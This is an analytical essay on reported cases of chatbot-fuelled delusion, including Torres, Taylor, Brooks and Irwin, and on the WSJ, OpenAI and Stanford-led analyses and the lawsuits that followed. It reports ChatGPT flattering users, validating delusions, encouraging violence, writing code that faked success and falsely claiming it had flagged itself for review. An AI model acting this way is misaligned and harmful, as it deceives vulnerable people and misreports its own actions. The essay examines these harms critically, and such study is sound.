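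Hill had known that chatbots could flatter people and make things up. But in a passage quoted in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, she wrote that she had not understood how far they could go into "a fictional role-play mode that lasted days or weeks". Torres did not know he was in a role play. He had thought of ChatGPT as a powerful search engine, and he trusted it partly because of its work on the spreadsheets.

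### The confession

*Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that the delusion lifted after Torres asked ChatGPT follow-up questions. ChatGPT then "confessed" that it had been manipulating him and advised him to tell the press, including Hill. Some coverage repeated the confession almost as news, as in Gizmodo's headline, *ChatGPT Tells Users to Alert the Media That It Is Trying to 'Break' People*.

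ChatGPT produced the confession in the same way as the story about the Breakers, by writing a likely continuation of the conversation. After a week of talk about false worlds and hidden controllers, a confession from the controller is a likely reply to a user who voices suspicion. Sycophancy makes it more likely still, because the agreeable reply to "you deceived me" is "yes, I did." The model had no record of its motives to draw on, though the confession sounds like an admission by someone who remembers what they intended. If Torres had asked it to defend its honesty, it might have written an equally fluent defence.

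The confession also prolonged the drama. It gave Torres another urgent task, and discovering a machine that set out to break people was more exciting than discovering a program that had continued a story badly.

OpenAI could still be at fault, because a company can build a product that keeps people talking when it harms them, even if the software intends nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would soon comment on the Lewis case too, told Hill that to a corporation, a person slowly going insane looks like "an additional monthly user." OpenAI's account of its April update gives this worry some support, since the company had used people's approval as a training signal. But evidence for the charge has to come from how the company trained and tested the model, because a chatbot's account of its own motives adds none.

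Torres was one of many people whom ChatGPT sent to reporters. Hill and her colleagues received a stream of similar messages, and The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch with reality* reports that the chatbot had recommended her as "empathetic" and "grounded". Her published work on AI probably made ChatGPT more likely to suggest her. The messages show that others had experiences like Torres's, and that ChatGPT was referring people in distress to a journalist, who could publicise their claims but not provide treatment.

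### Gruber's objection

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, attacked the story on the day it came out. He objected to the claim in Hill's opening sentence that ChatGPT distorted Torres's sense of reality and almost killed him. Gruber (2025) did not defend ChatGPT's answers and agreed that it had fed the paranoia and delusions of "an already unwell person", but he saw "zero evidence" that it had caused the delusions. He pointed out that Torres was already taking sleeping pills, anti-anxiety medication and ketamine, and had brought up the simulation himself. Gruber compared the article to *Reefer Madness*, the 1930s film that blamed cannabis for insanity.

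The medication suggests that Torres had trouble with sleep or anxiety before May. Both are common, and neither is a break with reality. Gruber also assumed that Torres had a prescription for the ketamine, but the passage he quoted does not mention one. Torres raised the subject of simulation in his opening question, but this does not show that he already believed he was living in one. Philosophers discuss the idea seriously, and many people who have seen *The Matrix* have wondered about it.

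Torres and his mother told Hill that he had never had the kind of mental illness that could make him lose touch with reality, and Hill reported this. Gruber attributed a broader claim to her, that ChatGPT had made a "completely mentally healthy man" dangerously ill. Torres's mother is a useful second witness because she would probably have known about an earlier breakdown or hospital stay. But she may not have known about her adult son's private fears, and neither of them could rule out a vulnerability that had never shown itself.

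Gruber was therefore right that the story does not prove ChatGPT caused the delusion, and Hill claimed more in her opening than her evidence supported. His own view that Torres was delusional before he typed the question is no better supported. ChatGPT's advice about drugs and its answer about the roof were dangerous whether the delusion began before or during the conversation.

The distinction between feeding a delusion and causing one may also be too simple. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues point out in *The Rise of "AI Psychosis"* that people hold delusional ideas with varying degrees of conviction. Someone who half believes an idea may still give it up, but may be impossible to persuade once certain. A chatbot that makes someone certain does serious harm even if it didn't invent the idea. Jutla and his co-authors, who include Ragy Girgis, the psychosis researcher Futurism had consulted,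 think this describes many of the reported cases better than a delusion created from nothing.

Hill later expressed a similar view on The Jordan Harbinger Show, saying that the people affected were often lonely or isolated, and usually had "something else going on" when they turned to ChatGPT. One example from her June story was Allyson, a 29-year-old mother of two with no psychiatric history, who felt unseen in her marriage. She asked ChatGPT whether it could reach other planes of existence, as a Ouija board is supposed to. It replied that "the guardians are responding right now," confirming as fact a premise she had supplied, as it had with Torres. She came to believe that one of the guardians, Kael, was her true partner. In April she had a physical fight with her husband, and a divorce followed.

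Hill also told Harbinger that men in these spirals tended to believe they had made scientific discoveries, while women tended to have spiritual delusions. Several reported cases do not fit that pattern. The mechanic in Idaho and the man who called ChatGPT "Mama" both had religious beliefs about it, and Alexander Taylor, from Hill's own June story, believed he had met a conscious being inside it.

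### The death of Alexander Taylor

Taylor was 35 and lived in Port St. Lucie, Florida. Hill reported his death in June, and Rolling Stone later examined the case using his transcripts. Taylor had used ChatGPT without trouble before he began writing a dystopian novel with its help. He then became interested in building an AI with something like a human soul, and grew attached to a ChatGPT character he called Juliet. His father, Kent, told WPTV (*Port St. Lucie father warns of AI concerns after son's deadly encounter with police*) that in mid-April Juliet said she was being killed and wanted revenge. Taylor believed OpenAI had murdered her, and grieved for her as he would for a person.

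On 25 April Alexander Taylor told ChatGPT that he meant to provoke the police into shooting him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot's first replies seemed to encourage his anger, and that its safety filters responded only later, urging him to get help. The same day he punched his father, Kent Taylor, during an argument about the chatbot. Kent called the police, hoping they would take his son for a psychiatric evaluation. Alexander charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead. Kent says they ignored a mental health crisis, while the police chief says they had no time to use anything less than lethal force.

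Taylor's death is the gravest outcome in Hill's story, but it is weak evidence on whether a chatbot can make a healthy person ill, because his father said he had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. Al-Sibai reports in *ChatGPT Encouraged Man as He Swore to Kill Sam Altman* that he had also stopped taking his medication without his father's knowledge. He had learned how to get around ChatGPT's safeguards, so an ordinary user would not have seen some of its replies. The flattering April update cannot explain how the crisis began, because it was released after Juliet's supposed death. The transcripts do show ChatGPT encouraging a man who was in obvious danger. Taylor's father, Kent, still thinks the technology can be useful, and used ChatGPT to write his son's obituary because he was too distraught to write it himself.

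### Three weeks with Allan Brooks

The accounts of Torres and Taylor left readers wondering how anyone could come to believe such things, and Hill told Harbinger that she wrote her next big story to explain it. She and her Times colleague Dylan Freedman obtained Allan Brooks's full conversation with ChatGPT, which ran to more than 3,000 pages. Brooks had spent about 300 hours on the conversation over 21 days in May 2025, or about 14 hours a day. Hill and Freedman read hundreds of pages, showed excerpts to experts, and published *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* on 8 August.

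Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter and father of three who lived near Toronto, had no history of mental illness. He had used ChatGPT for recipes and financial advice, and had begun to confide in it during his divorce. After his eight-year-old son showed him a video about the digits of pi, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms. The conversation moved on to irrational numbers and how engineers use pi. When Brooks said that mathematics should include time in its numbers, ChatGPT called the idea brilliant and asked whether he would like to develop it.

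Brooks and the chatbot named the theory "chronoarithmics", and Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence. ChatGPT suggested that the theory could transform logistics, then that it could break the encryption protecting payments and private messages. It wrote code to test this and reported that the code had worked. ChatGPT urged Brooks to warn the authorities about this apparent threat to the whole internet. He wrote to security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. When few people answered, ChatGPT told him that they were silent because his findings were so serious, and that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

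Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether what it was telling him was real, and each time it reassured him. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy." When he objected that he had never finished high school, it answered that many intelligent people hadn't, including Leonardo da Vinci.

His friends could not check the theory either. They had no training in mathematics, and some reasoned that if ChatGPT said it, it must be true. According to Futurism, he was also eating less, smoking a lot of cannabis and staying up late to work on the theory. Any of these could have affected his judgement, in addition to the chatbot's replies.

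Hill and Freedman took the mathematics to Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the world's leading mathematicians. He found no merit in it, and a summary of the podcast Galaxy Brain, on which Hill later discussed the case, gives his verdict as "nonsensical". Tao also explained why the successful test was weak evidence. A language model that has to write code to verify a claim will often "take the path of least resistance and just cheat." It may solve a toy version of the problem or write a program that prints a success message whatever happens. Brooks could not read the code well enough to tell. Spotting a smaller clue required no knowledge of code. Brooks once accidentally typed "chromoarithmics", with an m, and ChatGPT adopted the new spelling without comment.

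Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, placed the turning point early in the conversation, when ChatGPT began to treat Brooks's questions as signs of genius. She pointed to sycophancy and to the chatbot's commitment to its role. Like an improvising actor, a chatbot accepts what its partner has just said and adds to it, and each addition makes the scene harder to leave. Cross-chat memory probably made this worse, because ChatGPT could carry the scene into a new chat.

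Brooks might have recalled in an interview that he often asked for reassurance, but the full transcript shows that he asked more than 50 times. It also shows who introduced each idea. Brooks raised the idea about time and numbers, while ChatGPT supplied the praise, the danger to encryption and the duty to warn people. The families' screenshots in Futurism's cases could not show who had contributed what.

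Nina Vasan, the Stanford psychiatrist who had read screenshots for Futurism, reviewed the conversations and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features," though even 3,000 pages of text are not a medical examination. The therapist Brooks began seeing in July told Hill that he was not mentally ill. Both may be right, since Vasan was judging what he wrote in May and the therapist met him after the spiral had ended.

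### How Brooks got out

Near the end of the three weeks, Brooks described his discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini. Gemini replied that the chance of the scenario being real was "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and that language models can produce convincing but false narratives. He confronted ChatGPT, which eventually admitted that the scenario was not real. He told the Times that the realisation was "totally devastating". He later joined the Human Line Project's support group.

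Hill and Freedman tested whether Gemini was more sensible than ChatGPT by giving Gemini and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, long excerpts from Brooks's conversation to continue. In one of the messages, Brooks wrote that he had never doubted Lawrence and had not eaten that day. Both chatbots went along with the fantasy much as ChatGPT had. In a passage quoted by Longreads, the reporters concluded that Gemini had helped Brooks out of the fantasy because it received the whole scenario in a single opening message, which made the strangeness of the claims obvious, while ChatGPT had reached them gradually. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, told them that chatbots in long conversations can struggle to recognise that what they are saying has become absurd.

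The choice of model also matters, not just the length of the conversation. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London later posed as a user who believed reality was a simulation, in conversations of more than 100 turns. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, did worst, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to slow the user down. Companies can evidently train a model to resist a user's delusions for longer than GPT-4o did.

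### Adler's reading of the transcript

Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years as a safety researcher, read Hill and Freedman's article and asked Brooks for permission to study the whole conversation, which ran to more than a million words. He published an analysis in his newsletter in October 2025. As part of it, he ran Brooks's chats through publicly available classifiers, programs that label messages for particular qualities. OpenAI had earlier worked on these with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his "uniqueness".

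These figures support Toner's reading and show, as a few quotations could not, that the flattery ran through the entire conversation. They would be more informative alongside scores for ordinary chats, since a classifier that finds agreement in most conversations would find it here too. Adler's practical point is stronger. "If someone at OpenAI had been using the safety tools they built," he wrote, "the concerning signs were there." OpenAI has not said whether it was using those tools.

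Adler also revealed that at the end of the conversation, once Brooks understood what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI so that the company could protect other users. ChatGPT said that it was escalating the conversation for review and had submitted "multiple critical flags". When Brooks asked for proof, it gave him more detail about a process that did not exist. Wilkins explains in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether OpenAI's systems have flagged a chat. Adler knew this, but the replies were so insistent that he began to doubt himself and asked OpenAI, which confirmed that ChatGPT had no such ability.

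Adler's finding that ChatGPT falsely claimed to have reported itself bears directly on its confession to Torres that it had meant to manipulate him. Nobody could test that confession, but like the false claim, it was what an angry user wanted to hear.

Brooks had also written to OpenAI's support staff, telling them that ChatGPT had "a severe psychological impact" on him and including excerpts from the chats. They sent him generic replies, one of which explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. OpenAI later told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

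## The Wall Street Journal's analysis of published chat logs

In July 2025, a few weeks before The New York Times published Brooks's story, the Wall Street Journal columnist Julie Jargon described a similar case in *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025). Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old IT worker in Wisconsin, was on the autism spectrum and had no previous diagnosis of mental illness. He had used ChatGPT for several years, mostly to fix technical problems. In March, a few months after a painful breakup, he began discussing with it an idea for a faster-than-light spaceship. By May, ChatGPT had told him that his theory was correct.

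### Irwin's doubts and ChatGPT's answers

When Irwin told ChatGPT that it sounded like "a hype man", it answered that he "rewrote physics and made peace with AI". When he wrote that he hoped he wasn't crazy, it told him that crazy people don't stop to ask. At his birthday party, his mother, Dawn Gajdosik, suggested that something might be wrong with him. When he told ChatGPT, it replied, "She thought you were spiraling. You were ascending." He was hardly sleeping or eating by then, and ChatGPT answered "Not by any clinical standard" when he asked whether he was unwell.

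On 26 May Irwin acted aggressively towards his sister, and his mother took him to an emergency room. Staff diagnosed a severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms and noted delusions of grandeur. He entered a psychiatric hospital, left after a day against medical advice, and threatened to jump out of the car on the way home. A county crisis team took him back, and he stayed for 17 days. He had another manic episode in late June and lost his job.

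Clinicians therefore examined Irwin during his crisis, whereas Vasan had only Brooks's messages to judge by. Jargon also interviewed Irwin and his mother and read all his exchanges with ChatGPT from 1 May onwards, which leaves out March and April, when ChatGPT presumably began to treat the theory as serious. The exchanges she read came after OpenAI had withdrawn its overly flattering April update, so that update cannot explain them. Irwin told her that he would have gone to his mother for help if ChatGPT had confirmed his fears. If he is right, ChatGPT's reassurance delayed his treatment, whatever started the episode.

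Gajdosik prompted the confession in Jargon's headline. After finding hundreds of pages of flattery in her son's log, she typed "please self-report what went wrong", without mentioning his condition. ChatGPT answered that it had "failed to interrupt what could resemble a manic or dissociative episode". Futurism thought it was almost certainly telling her what she wanted to hear. Her request did assume that something had gone wrong, much as Torres's suspicions had invited a confession. But the answer she got mostly described a conversation that Jargon could read for herself, whereas nobody could check the motive that Torres's chatbot confessed to. The criticism is therefore supported by the log itself and doesn't depend on ChatGPT's apology.

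### How the reporters found the chats

Jargon's colleague Sam Schechner, a technology reporter in Paris, had been asking academics and doctors about chatbot-related mania. He heard that search engines might have indexed a huge number of ChatGPT conversations, according to *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, the Journal's entry for the Online Journalism Awards. He asked Sam Kessler, a data reporter in New York, to find and collect them.

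The conversations were public because ChatGPT let users share chats through links and, for a time, make those chats discoverable through search engines. OpenAI withdrew that option around the start of August 2025. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) attributes the decision to growing complaints about privacy. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, who said the feature had made it too easy for people to "accidentally share things". Some people had therefore made their chats public without meaning to.

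Copies of the published chats survived. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes one researcher's collection, and Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) describes 110,000 chats that the Internet Archive preserved. Both collections are close in size to the Journal's, but neither is known to be its source.

Schechner and Kessler analysed 96,000 transcripts that users had shared between May 2023 and August 2025. The Journal then reviewed more than 100 unusually long ones and identified dozens with "delusional characteristics". According to Slashdot's *WSJ Finds 'Dozens' of Delusional Claims from AI Chats*, these chats fitted the pattern that doctors and support-group organisers had described, in which ChatGPT validates pseudoscientific or mystical beliefs over a long conversation. The method is somewhat circular, because reporters who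 select chats for their resemblance to known cases cannot treat that resemblance as separate evidence of a pattern. But unlike many of the people in the earlier reporting, these users did not have to answer an appeal for stories or join a support group to be included.

### Starseed, the Antichrist and the Orion Equation

In one exchange of several hundred messages, ChatGPT confirmed that it was in contact with extraterrestrial beings and told the user that they were "Starseed" from the planet "Lyra", which is actually a constellation. In New Age writing, a starseed is a soul from another world, so ChatGPT could have learned the idea from existing texts. Later retellings changed who made the claim and about whom. Landymore wrote in *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis* that the chatbot called itself Starseed, while in Asia Business Daily's *After a 5-Hour Chat with ChatGPT*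 the user makes the claim. The difference matters because it determines whether ChatGPT supplied the belief or merely accepted it.

In late July 2025, ChatGPT told another user that the Antichrist would unleash a financial apocalypse within two months and that biblical giants were preparing to emerge from underground. Unlike most of the spiritual claims in these stories, the financial prediction had a deadline, which passed without the predicted collapse.

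The third example seems closer to the cases of Brooks and Irwin. A user who worked at a petrol station spent nearly five hours developing a new physics with ChatGPT, which they called "The Orion Equation". The user then said they were "going crazy thinking about this" and suggested stopping until the next day. ChatGPT sympathised, saying it could be overwhelming to think about the universe while working an everyday job. "But that doesn't mean you're crazy," it said, adding that some of history's greatest ideas had come from outside universities. This gave the user a reason to keep believing when they had a good reason to take a break. According to Asia Business Daily, the user later came back, asked hundreds more questions and requested a three-dimensional design for a cannabis water pipe.

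ChatGPT had given much the same reassurance to Irwin, to Brooks and to the man who thought the FBI was targeting him. Another chat in the Journal's collection contains the line "You're not crazy. You're cosmic royalty in human skin". These users probably never met, so it is more likely that ChatGPT treated a worry about sanity as a request for comfort than that they copied the phrase from one another. The analysis's most useful addition to the earlier reporting was to show that this reply recurred.

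In its award entry, the Journal also claimed that the longer people talked to chatbots, the more likely the chatbots were to steer them into delusion. That may be true, but this analysis could not establish it, because the reporters read the long chats and did not compare them with a sample of short ones.

### Why no rate follows from the 96,000 chats

The Journal's counts are not a sound basis for estimating how common delusional chats are. If "dozens" means 50, that is about 0.05% of the 96,000 chats, but this percentage treats every unread chat as free of delusion, and nobody read the great majority of them. Fifty is also about half of the 100 or so chats the reporters did read, but they chose those chats for their length, and a delusional spiral takes time to develop.

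Even if someone had read all of it, the collection would not represent ChatGPT's users, because people chose which chats to share. Landymore nevertheless called it a "random assortment". Someone who believes they have overturned physics has a reason to publish the conversation, while fear of FBI surveillance is a reason to hide one. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The reporters also counted conversations rather than users, and one enthusiastic user may have shared several.

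Chat logs also cannot prove what a user believed. One Slashdot commenter suspected that users had manufactured many of the chats by steering ChatGPT towards bizarre answers. Another replied that a close friend was sincerely convinced he had awakened several AIs. Both kinds of user exist, and their transcripts could look the same. Jargon thought Irwin's log read like "an intricate role-play", and only his account and hospital records showed that he had meant it. The Journal had no such records for the anonymous chats, and it was reasonably careful to write that the users "appeared to believe" what ChatGPT told them.

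### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI could examine unpublished conversations. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The announcement gave only the percentage, which Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted into 560,000 people. Its closeness to the illustrative 0.05% is a coincidence, since the 0.07% is a share of users in a week and the 0.05% is a share of published conversations over more than two years.

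OpenAI called the estimate an initial one that "may change materially". It also warned that a system sensitive enough to find rare cases will flag some healthy people. Suppose, hypothetically, that 300 of every million users are in such a crisis, and that the system finds 240 of them. If it also wrongly flags 460 of the other 999,700, it reports 700 people, or 0.07%. Most of those 700 people are well, even though the system misjudged fewer than one in 2,000 healthy users. The true figure could also be higher than 0.07% if the system misses many cases.

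The estimate does not cover the months when most of the reported spirals happened. According to a New York Times passage in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, OpenAI's staff sampled the conversations for it after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who studied Brooks's transcript, had already warned against relying on such disclosures. Raicu quotes him as writing that AI companies tend to publish what suggests they are "on top of mental health impacts". Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users* reports that Adler called the October figures a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI had given no rates from earlier months for comparison. "Prove it," he wrote of the company's claim to have dealt with the problem.

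Adler's warning applies better to the improvements OpenAI announced than to the accompanying figure of half a million people in a possible crisis, which is unflattering to the company. OpenAI said its latest model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. On a set of deliberately difficult mental health conversations, it scored the new version of GPT-5 at 92% and the version from 15 August at 27%. Nine days before that older version was released, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had told reporters that OpenAI had cracked down on sycophancy in GPT-5. The test overstates how often the August version failed ordinary users, because OpenAI picked hard cases, but the results still make Turley's assurance look premature.

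Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's prevalence figure. Members of the council that advises the company on wellbeing did not know how it had reached the number, according to an investigation by The Observer, republished as Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026). One member told the newspaper that parts of the company's work were "opaque".

### The Stanford-led study

Jared Moore, whose earlier tests with imaginary patients Futurism had covered, took part in a study of far fewer people in much greater depth. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 labels for what a message might contain, such as a chatbot's claim to be sentient or a user's thoughts of violence. A Google language model then labelled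 every message, taking the three messages before it into account.

The chatbots showed sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages (the paper's introduction gives more than 80%). They ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long on average. In response to 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged it or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged violence in a third of cases. One passage of the paper gives 17% instead, but that figure may be a mix-up with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbots discouraged violence.

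To check the labels, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each one. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The human judges averaged 0.613 with one another, and the model averaged 0.566 against their majority view. Agreement was weaker on some codes. The model scored only 0.08 on the code for chatbots misrepresenting their own abilities, so the totals for that code are nearly useless.

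The researchers checked the most serious codes by hand. They confirmed 82 of the 133 messages the model had flagged as violent thoughts. More than a third of the flags were wrong, even though the team had set a stricter threshold for this code. OpenAI's figure depends on similar automated judgements about similarly rare messages, so this result is a good reason to treat it with caution.

The sycophancy total also requires careful interpretation. Its most common component after grand significance is the "reflective summary", in which a chatbot restates what the user has said. Chatbots do this in many harmless conversations, and the study has no ordinary users for comparison. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their codes can appear in non-delusional chats and do not offer them as a test for delusion.

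Some of the 19 users sent their logs through the Human Line Project, reporters referred others, and several had already appeared in prominent articles. Journalists had corroborated what happened in some of these users' lives, so role play is a less likely explanation for their logs than for the Journal's anonymous chats. The team left out logs with no sign of delusion, so the study cannot show how common delusion is. OpenAI helped fund the research through a gift and free use of its models.

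None of this shows whether the chatbot or the illness came first. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, UCSF psychiatrist Karthik Sarma told López González that heavy chatbot use might simply be a symptom, like the many showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic. UCSF and Stanford researchers plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which could show whether symptoms appeared before the long conversations began.

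### Company changes and lawsuits

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged rare cases in which ChatGPT had failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It promised better detection tools and began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. Two days later, Anthropic said it had told Claude to point out mistakes and missing evidence in users' theories "rather than validating them", and to avoid reinforcing beliefs that seemed to come from mania or psychosis.

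Earlier coverage or the reporters' questions may have caused both changes, but the Journal's article on the chat logs cannot have, because it already reported them. In response to the Journal's questions, Anthropic said only that it regularly conducts safety research and updates its models accordingly.

The lawsuits are more clearly connected to the reporting because some of the same people appear in both. Irwin filed one of seven suits against OpenAI in California in November 2025, and the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists another by Brooks. Irwin's complaint uses the ChatGPT "self-assessment" that Jargon had reported in July, though that does not mean her article led him to sue.

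Steakin (2025), in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*, reports further details from the complaint, which alleges that Irwin sent more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours and spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities between May and August. The complaint also quotes medical records that mention "grandiose hallucinations". Morrin had noticed that the cases described in the press lacked hallucinations, and Jargon's article mentioned none. If the complaint quotes the records correctly, hallucinations may be missing from press accounts partly because of what reporters were told. OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings.

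In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general sent chatbot developers a letter demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", as Moore and colleagues note. The press had been covering such outputs for seven months by then, but the timing does not show that any particular article prompted the letter.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the eight allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused it by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping to plan violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. The eight suits are not independent findings, because the states share lawyers and the complaints contain long identical passages. In *Another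 Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) trace many of the claims to the states' earlier case against Meta, which was settled in August. There is better evidence that the suits were modelled on that case than on any article about delusional spirals.

The private cases have moved slowly. In February 2026, a San Francisco court consolidated twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' legal team in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group included 33 lawsuits by 1 December. Many of them concern suicide rather than delusion. In some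 of its filings, OpenAI has argued that users who were harmed had broken its terms of service. It is still undecided whether the company can be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.
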